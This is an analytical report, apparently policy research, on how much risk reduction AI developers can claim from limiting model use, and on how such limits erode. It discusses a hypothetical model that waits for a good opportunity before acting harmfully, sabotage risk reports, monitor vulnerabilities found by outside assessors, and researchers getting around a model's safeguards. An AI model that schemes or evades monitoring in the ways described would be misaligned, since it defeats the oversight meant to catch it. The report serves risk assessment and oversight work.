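Staff want wider permissions because limits get in the way of their work. The developer in the earlier example earned a credit of 20 by giving its agent read-only access in 950 of 1,000 high-stakes tasks. If engineers regain write access for another tenth of those 950 tasks at the start of each quarter after the first, the year contains about 193 high-stakes opportunities instead of 50, and the credit falls to 5.2, even though each request may be sensible.

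The drawbacks of a limit are also easier to see than its benefits, because nobody can count the disasters it prevented. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it could report that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Users notice those refusals and complain about them.

People come to trust a system when they use it without incident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Because those shuttles returned safely, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, even as it got worse. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She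 concluded that the people involved had mostly followed their organization's rules.

A developer could follow a similar sequence by doubling an agent's use after every quarter without an incident. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew nothing about the failure rate at the start should give the second quarter, with twice as many tasks, only a one-in-three chance of also passing without an incident. The staff who approve the increase may be much more confident than that.

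The comparison with shuttles and factories has several weaknesses. NASA's engineers had damaged seals to examine, whereas a model that waits for a good opportunity may leave no trace before it acts. Rasmussen's drift happens without a decision, but developers often loosen limits on purpose, announce the change and add new safeguards at the same time. Some of that loosening is justified because testing has reduced the ignorance that prompted the limit. The safety boundary also moves more in AI, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same permissions, while a seal's tolerance for heat stays roughly the same from one flight to the next. Studies of drift usually start from an accident and work backward, so they leave out organizations that relaxed their rules and came to no harm. Rasmussen's and Vaughan's work helps explain why a limit might loosen, but it doesn't provide a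 rate at which limits loosen.

### What became of actual restrictions

A rate has to come from the history of restrictions on AI models, which is short.

| Restriction | Start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: only a small version public | February 2019 | OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 |
| Claude Mythos Preview: a limited group of security partners | April 2026 | Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9 |
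| Claude Mythos 5 and its successors: vetted partners | June 2026 | Still restricted in November, though more organizations could apply |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5: US export controls | June 12, 2026 | The government lifted the controls on June 30 |
| Model 2: internal use only | By August 2026 | Anthropic had no plans to release it |
| OpenAI's Astra: slower release | August 2026 | A version was public by November |
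| Gemini 4 Argon: vetted cyber defenders | September 30, 2026 | Google opened it to consumers and businesses on October 13 |

OpenAI initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then published larger and larger versions over nine months. By the time it released the largest, the case for the limit had weakened, as OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and outsiders had already built comparable models.

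Anthropic made a similar decision about Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. The limit was temporary from the start. The announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gave the company's "eventual goal" as letting users deploy Mythos-class models at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. In June Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough. The main ones are classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

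The limit on Mythos Preview technically held, because the public got a different model, Fable 5. But Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. A credit attached to the name "Mythos Preview" would have remained in place after June 9, even though the public could by then use a model at least as capable. An analyst should therefore define exposure by class of model, so that a developer can't keep credit for its restrictions while releasing equally capable models under new names.

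Anthropic's April condition for release was mainly about misuse, and a classifier that screens requests doesn't remove a flaw from the weights. Anthropic did test the model's alignment and found little misaligned behavior, about as much as in its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But the timing of the release depended on progress against misuse, not misalignment. The public release also removed Anthropic's reason for excluding the two outside pathways from its April assessment, and its August risk report did consider outside use.

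Anthropic has also loosened the limits on what Fable can do. It launched the model with a very broad biology filter and later narrowed the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that holding the model back until a more precise filter was ready would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". Anthropic has been slower to widen access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. In June it had no clear timeline for a broader program. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations could apply through two "recently expanded" verification programs.

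Google's limit on Argon was much shorter. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that the company was still adjusting its guardrails with feedback from early testers and wanted stronger safeguards against misuse before a broad release. Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and Google's search engine (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*). Even if nobody outside Google had used Argon during those 13 days, average outside exposure over the year would be 96% of the unrestricted level, for a credit of 1.04.

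While outsiders waited, Google's own teams were due to receive a version of Argon without the guardrails against hacking. Google also raised the model's maximum response length from 64,000 tokens to 1 million. Companies present such changes as product improvements, but an analyst who had credited the old maximum as a limit on task length would have to withdraw most of that credit.

The US government imposed the sharpest tightening on June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in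 more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and public access resumed the next day. A suspension of less than three weeks makes little difference to a credit covering the whole year.

Model 2 is the clearest case of a model kept inside the company. Anthropic said it did "not currently have plans" to release it, which leaves the company free to release it later. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. The delay lasted months at most.

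In November an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. Mills also describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell outsiders products built on them. Access would then stay limited while internal use grew, so a reviewer who checked only who had access would miss the increase.

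### A rough rate of removal

These cases allow a crude estimate of how long a limit on outside access lasts. GPT-2 stayed restricted for nine months, Mythos-class models for about two and Argon for less than half a month. The version of Mythos with fewer safeguards had been restricted for about seven months by November. In total there were about 18 months of restriction and three removals, or one removal for every six months of restriction. The count excludes Model 2 because Anthropic had never intended to release it.

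If a limit to 10% of full use has a constant chance of removal, at a rate of μ a year, it can be expected to hold for a share (1 − e^(−μ))/μ of the first year. If μ is 2, this share is 43%. Average exposure over the year is then 0.43 × 10% + 0.57 × 100%, or 61%, and the credit is 1/0.61, or about 1.6.

Three removals are far too few to support a precise rate, and one of them happened when models were much less capable. The calculation is more useful in reverse. A limit to 10% warrants a credit of 5 over a year only if the chance that the developer removes it within that year is at most about one in five. Claiming the full tenfold credit assumes that this chance is zero.

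### The pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew

Companies also make promises about what they will do if risks grow. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set required safeguards for different levels of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that contains no such unilateral commitment.

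Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability levels had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, the company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

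Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

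Two narrower promises to delay remain, both for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to loosen limits would be greatest.

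Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The defense is that a pledge the company would not have kept reduced no risk, so withdrawing it openly was more honest than weakening the definitions until compliance was easy. Both views support giving conditional promises little credit. Such a promise requires little of a company until its condition is met, so years of keeping it are weak evidence that it will hold when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic dropped its pledge after 29 months, before reaching the levels where it expected the requirements to become hardest to meet.

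### What makes a credit last

The simplest protection is an expiry date, which doesn't make the limit any stronger but keeps people from relying on a claim after the facts behind it have changed. Suppose a developer guarantees to hold use at 10% for six months and promises nothing afterward. The credit is 10 for those six months, but only 1.8 over a full year, because the analyst has to assume full use once the guarantee ends.

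A usage ceiling triggers a reassessment when use reaches a set level instead of on a set date. In the example where use doubles every three months, suppose the developer must stop growth for a month after each doubling while it reassesses the risk. The pauses alone raise the first-year credit from 2.0 to 2.7. If reviewers refuse further growth at the first reassessment and use stays at 20% for the rest of the year, the credit is 5.4. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether reviewers can block further growth.

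When a limit is technically enforced, loosening it has to be deliberate. If software refuses the 100,001st task, somebody has to change a setting to allow it, and the change leaves a record. Under the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it lacked a tool that could reliably check users' nationality in real time. A rule on paper can also go unenforced without anyone noticing. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons classifier affected 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

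The cause of a limit also affects how long it will last. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once the company had enough computing capacity. Such a limit lowers exposure while it lasts, but it will end when new data centers open, regardless of the safety evidence.

It is harder for a developer to loosen a limit unilaterally when outsiders verify it or the law requires it. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. The table compares the five conditions with the commitments that developers had made, or the law required, by late 2026. The entries on Anthropic's policy use the February version, which Anthropic had revised three times by the end of May.

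| Condition | Closest commitment or duty | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | Earlier claims don't lapse if circumstances change between reports |
| Usage ceiling | Anthropic has a threshold for models that it relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets | A number |
| Technical enforcement | Classifiers restrict Fable, and Anthropic vets organizations that want Mythos | Anthropic can relax either one |
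| Outside verification | Anthropic promises outside review of some risk reports and early government testing of some models | Review is compulsory only for highly capable models with heavily redacted reports |
| Legal duty | California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027, require companies to publish safety frameworks | A limit on the amount of use |

To address drift, Anthropic's policy also requires the company to either keep safeguards as its risk reports describe them or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. The company should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. If it judges that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion within 30 days. A reviewer can use these disclosures to correct a credit, but often only after the change.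 If use doubles every three months and the next report is six months away, exposure can quadruple before the company has to explain why.

OpenAI's new requirements could turn out to be stronger. To give them any credit, an analyst would need to know what level of risk or use stops a release, who decides, and whether the company can waive the rule when a rival releases first.

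## Combining the credits in one estimate and reviewing it

A developer usually applies several limits at once, and a model can fail in more than one way. A risk estimate therefore has to add up the risk that remains from each kind of failure when all the limits are in place.

### Adding up the illustrative case

The table combines the three types of failure in the illustrative case. Each row keeps the measures from the rows above it.

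| Measures in place | Type A (independent) | Type B (shared fault) | Type C (waits for an opportunity) | Total | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.50% | 2.5% | 1 |
| Tenfold cut in use | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.43% | 1.5% | 1.6 |
| Tool limits that may leak | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.07% | 1.2% | 2.1 |
| Stop at the first precursor | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.27% | 9.4 |

Cutting the number of tasks from 1,000,000 a year to 100,000 lowers the type A risk tenfold, because those failures are independent and rare. It doesn't lower the type B risk, because a model with the shared fault would still fail about 100 times. It lowers the type C risk only a little, because a model waiting for a good opportunity would still meet two on average. The overall credit for cutting 90% of the tasks is therefore 1.6.

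The tool limits remove 95% of type C's good opportunities but have a 5% chance of failing for the whole year. The analyst cautiously assumes that the limits don't affect type A. In the last row, the developer stops all use at the first sign of type B. Nine firings in ten are harmless precursors, so this prevents the harm nine times out of ten. Stopping use in this way counts as monitoring rather than a restriction, and the combined credit for the two restrictions is only 2.1.

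The totals are sums of the probabilities, so they count a year with two catastrophes twice and slightly overstate the chance of at least one. If the three types are independent, the exact figure for the first row is 2.48%, which is negligibly different from the total.

The credit for any one measure depends on which others are already in place. The cut in use gets a credit of 1.6 if the analyst enters it first. With the tool limits and the stop already in place, the cut lowers the risk from 1.4% at 1,000,000 tasks to 0.27%, for a credit of 5.3. Both figures are correct, so a developer could quote the larger one. A reviewer should therefore ask for the credit of the whole set, and for the total risk with each measure removed in turn. Here that risk would be 1.4% without the cut, 1.2% without the stop and 0.63% without the tool limits.

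### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and recalculates the total. The table starts from the 0.27% total in the last row above and lists the inputs in order of their effect.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of type B firings that are precursors | 90% | 99% to 50% | 0.18% to 0.67% |
| Chance that staff notice a precursor | 100% | 100% to 10% | 0.27% to 0.69% |
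| Type A risk at full use | 1.0% | 0.33% to 3% | 0.20% to 0.47% |
| Probability that type B exists | 1.0% | 0.33% to 3% | 0.20% to 0.47% |
| Good opportunities for type C left by the cut in use | 2 | 2 to 20 | 0.27% to 0.53% |
| Probability that type C exists | 0.50% | 0.17% to 1.5% | 0.22% to 0.40% |
| Time to stop after the first firing | None | None to one week | 0.27% to 0.43% |
| Leak probability of the tool limits | 5% | 1% to 20% | 0.25% to 0.32% |

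The share of precursors affects the total most, closely followed by the chance that staff notice them. If type B gave no warning, the total would return to 1.2% and the credit to 2.1. The leak probability matters least, because the tool limits act only on type C, which is the smallest part of the total. This ranking depends on the ranges, which are invented like the other numbers, so a reviewer of a real estimate should ask for the reasons behind each range.

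Changing one input at a time can also miss the combined effect of several unfavorable inputs. If only half of the firings are precursors and staff notice only half of those, the total is 0.83% and the credit falls to 3.0.

The relative weights of the three types affect the separate credits far more than the combined credit. For the cut in use alone, the credit is 10 if all the risk comes from type A and 1 if it all comes from type B. For the full set of measures, the credit stays between 7.5 and 10 whatever the weights, because each type has at least one measure that works against it. A developer that can't tell which type it faces should therefore prefer a varied set of measures to a very strict version of one.

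Growing use lowers the credit more than most of the errors in the table do. If use starts at a rate of 100,000 tasks a year, doubles every three months and levels off at the unrestricted rate of 1,000,000 after about ten months, the agent carries out about 494,000 tasks in the first year. Type A rises to 0.49% and type C to 0.21%. Type B stays at 0.10%, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks appears within days. The total is 0.80%, and the credit for the year is 3.1 instead of 9.4.

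### When credits overlap

An analyst who skips the addition and multiplies the credits for the separate restrictions will get a wrong estimate when two restrictions remove the same tasks.

Credits for two limits shouldn't be multiplied when the limits remove the same tasks. Suppose that restricting the agent to internal use would leave 100,000 of its 1,000,000 tasks, and that a cap would also allow 100,000. Each limit alone gets a credit of 10 for type A failures. If the developer applies both, the cap removes no more tasks, because internal use is already down to 100,000. The credit for both together is therefore 10. Multiplying would give 100, which would be right only if 10,000 tasks remained.

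If the first restriction removes a share x₁ of the exposure, the second removes x₂, and x₁₂ is the share that either one would remove by itself, then

share left = 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁₂

Multiplying the credits is correct only if x₁₂ equals x₁ × x₂, which is 81% when each restriction removes 90% of the tasks. In the example, x₁₂ is 90%, so a tenth of the tasks remain. If it were 80%, no tasks would remain, and multiplying would understate the credit. The analyst can avoid this problem by counting the tasks that remain with every restriction in place.

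Limits can also fail together. Suppose a developer blocks internet access, makes its code read-only and limits which agents can start other programs. Each limit removes 90% of the exposure that the others leave, so if all three were certain to hold, the credit would be 1,000. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing completely, the credit is about 330. But if one settings file controls all three, and a mistake in it has a 5% chance of disabling them all, the credit is about 20. A fourth limit controlled by the same file would barely increase the credit.

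A mistake that causes a failure could also disable the measure meant to catch it. In the illustrative case, suppose the tool limits and the logs that reveal precursors depend on the same software, which fails in 5% of cases. In those cases, the type B risk returns to 1.0%. Its average rises from 0.10% to 0.145%, and the credit for the whole set drops from 9.4 to 8.0.

### A reviewer's questions

The table turns these problems into questions for a developer that claims a credit, with the evidence that would answer each one.

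| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In what unit does the developer count exposure, and does harm follow that unit? | Logs of high-stakes opportunities with and without the restriction, and the rule for classifying them |
| Does the developer treat failures as independent, shared or timed? | A separate estimate for each type, with failure rates by model version and kind of task |
| Which pathways stay open? | A weight for each pathway, the customer list, and records of what internal agents can reach |
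| Do the limits hold? | Results of attempts to break them, dates of configuration checks, and the share of environments that turned out to be open |
| Do any credits overlap? | A count of tasks left under all the limits together, and a list of the settings and staff that each limit depends on |
| Would staff see a precursor and act on it? | Past alerts, what staff did about them and how long it took |
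| When does the credit expire? | Monthly use, an end date or usage ceiling, and the names of those who can loosen the limit |

If a developer can't say whether failures would be independent or come from a shared fault, the reviewer should assume a shared fault. For a modest cut in use, the credit is then often close to 1, meaning almost no reduction in risk. Missing evidence that a limit holds matters less, because the reviewer can assume a high probability of leaks and still allow some credit.

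Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, describes exposure in words, such as "used heavily within Anthropic". Its account of current use contains no counts, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether use doubled in the following quarter. The account does list the kinds of work involved, including model training, security and deployment safeguards, and notes that some of this work runs without a human operator. These details would be a good starting point for counting high-stakes opportunities.

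Anthropic names three possible causes of sabotage: a model that persistently pursues dangerous goals, one that pursues them only in some situations, and one that makes innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. These are close to types C, B and A. But a single rating, "very low but not negligible", covers all three, so a reviewer can't work out how the risk depends on the amount of use. Anthropic is more specific about severity, giving priority to versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

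The report is strongest on pathways, because it assesses all eight separately. The best evidence on whether the safeguards hold came from outside Anthropic a month later. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. As for expiry, Anthropic sets no level of use that would trigger a new report early.

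These gaps do little to weaken the February rating, because it rests on evidence about the model rather than on limited use. Opus 4.6 was on general release, so the credit for restricting its release is 1. The gaps would matter much more in a report that relied on a restriction, as Anthropic's April report did when it left out two pathways because few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview.

The August report has a similar gap, since none of the four limitations Anthropic lists for misalignment concerns how much the company uses its models. The limitations are that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognize tests more often, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published the estimate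 on August 14 with coverage ending on July 15, so it was already a month old when readers first saw it. If use doubles every three months, it grows by about a quarter in a month.

### What METR's reviews have found

METR has repeatedly accepted a developer's conclusion while criticizing the argument for it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that both METR and an internal Anthropic team endorsed the company's risk estimate but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

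A review from May 2026 shows how much depends on the raw data. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that catastrophe was very unlikely to result from Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". Based on Anthropic's original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research. A reviewer of a credit might similarly find that a developer has recorded tasks with no known risk level as harmless.

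METR has also looked at whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Such access matters for models used only internally, because outsiders may never have tested the model that a company restricts most.

By contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review of Anthropic's August section on misalignment "relatively lightweight". They wrote it under an older agreement and expect different terms in future.

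METR saw much more for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish little of it. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers would most want to judge that kind of evidence for themselves.

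### What embedded assessors can see and publish

Some questions on the reviewer's list are hard to answer without working inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. For example, a risk may depend on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, which tests of a finished model can't show.

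Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

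OpenAI announced its own program with four outside groups in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for agreeing on scope, settling disputes and publishing results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the details for those two groups. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, another of the four, studies what happens inside a model as it works.

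| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what the company's own risk teams see | Its own assessments, without a veto. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and behavior that monitors flagged | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential information |
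| METR at OpenAI | Samples of transcripts, model versions and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Its findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |
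| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics think OpenAI's program falls short of what the company promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had offered "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Altman's pledge has not been met. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

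Some of the publishing rules directly affect credits for restricted use. Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee, but not the public, could check a claim about a model kept inside the company. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule could keep an engineer's remark that colleagues routinely bypass a limit from being published, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

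Assessors' right to disclose limits on their access helps reviewers decide how much credit to give. METR can say whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. A reviewer who learns that an assessor asked for usage logs and didn't get them has good reason to lower the credit.

The assessors' findings should help most with the questions about dependence and precursors. Apollo will look for signs that models have tried to undermine oversight during internal use, and will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will search for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week exercise. But OpenAI's first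 assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so counts of high-stakes use will probably still have to come from the company.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify much yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators. The criticism applies to a rating such as "very low", but less to a precisely stated credit. An assessor with access to the logs can check a claim that high-stakes opportunities fell from 1,000 to 50, or that one environment in 20 was open to the internet.

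Such a check would also be easier to publish than most evidence about risk. Anthropic regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a developer might regard its usage figures the same way. But a credit is a ratio, so an assessor could confirm that a restriction had cut high-stakes opportunities by a factor of 20 without revealing how many there were.
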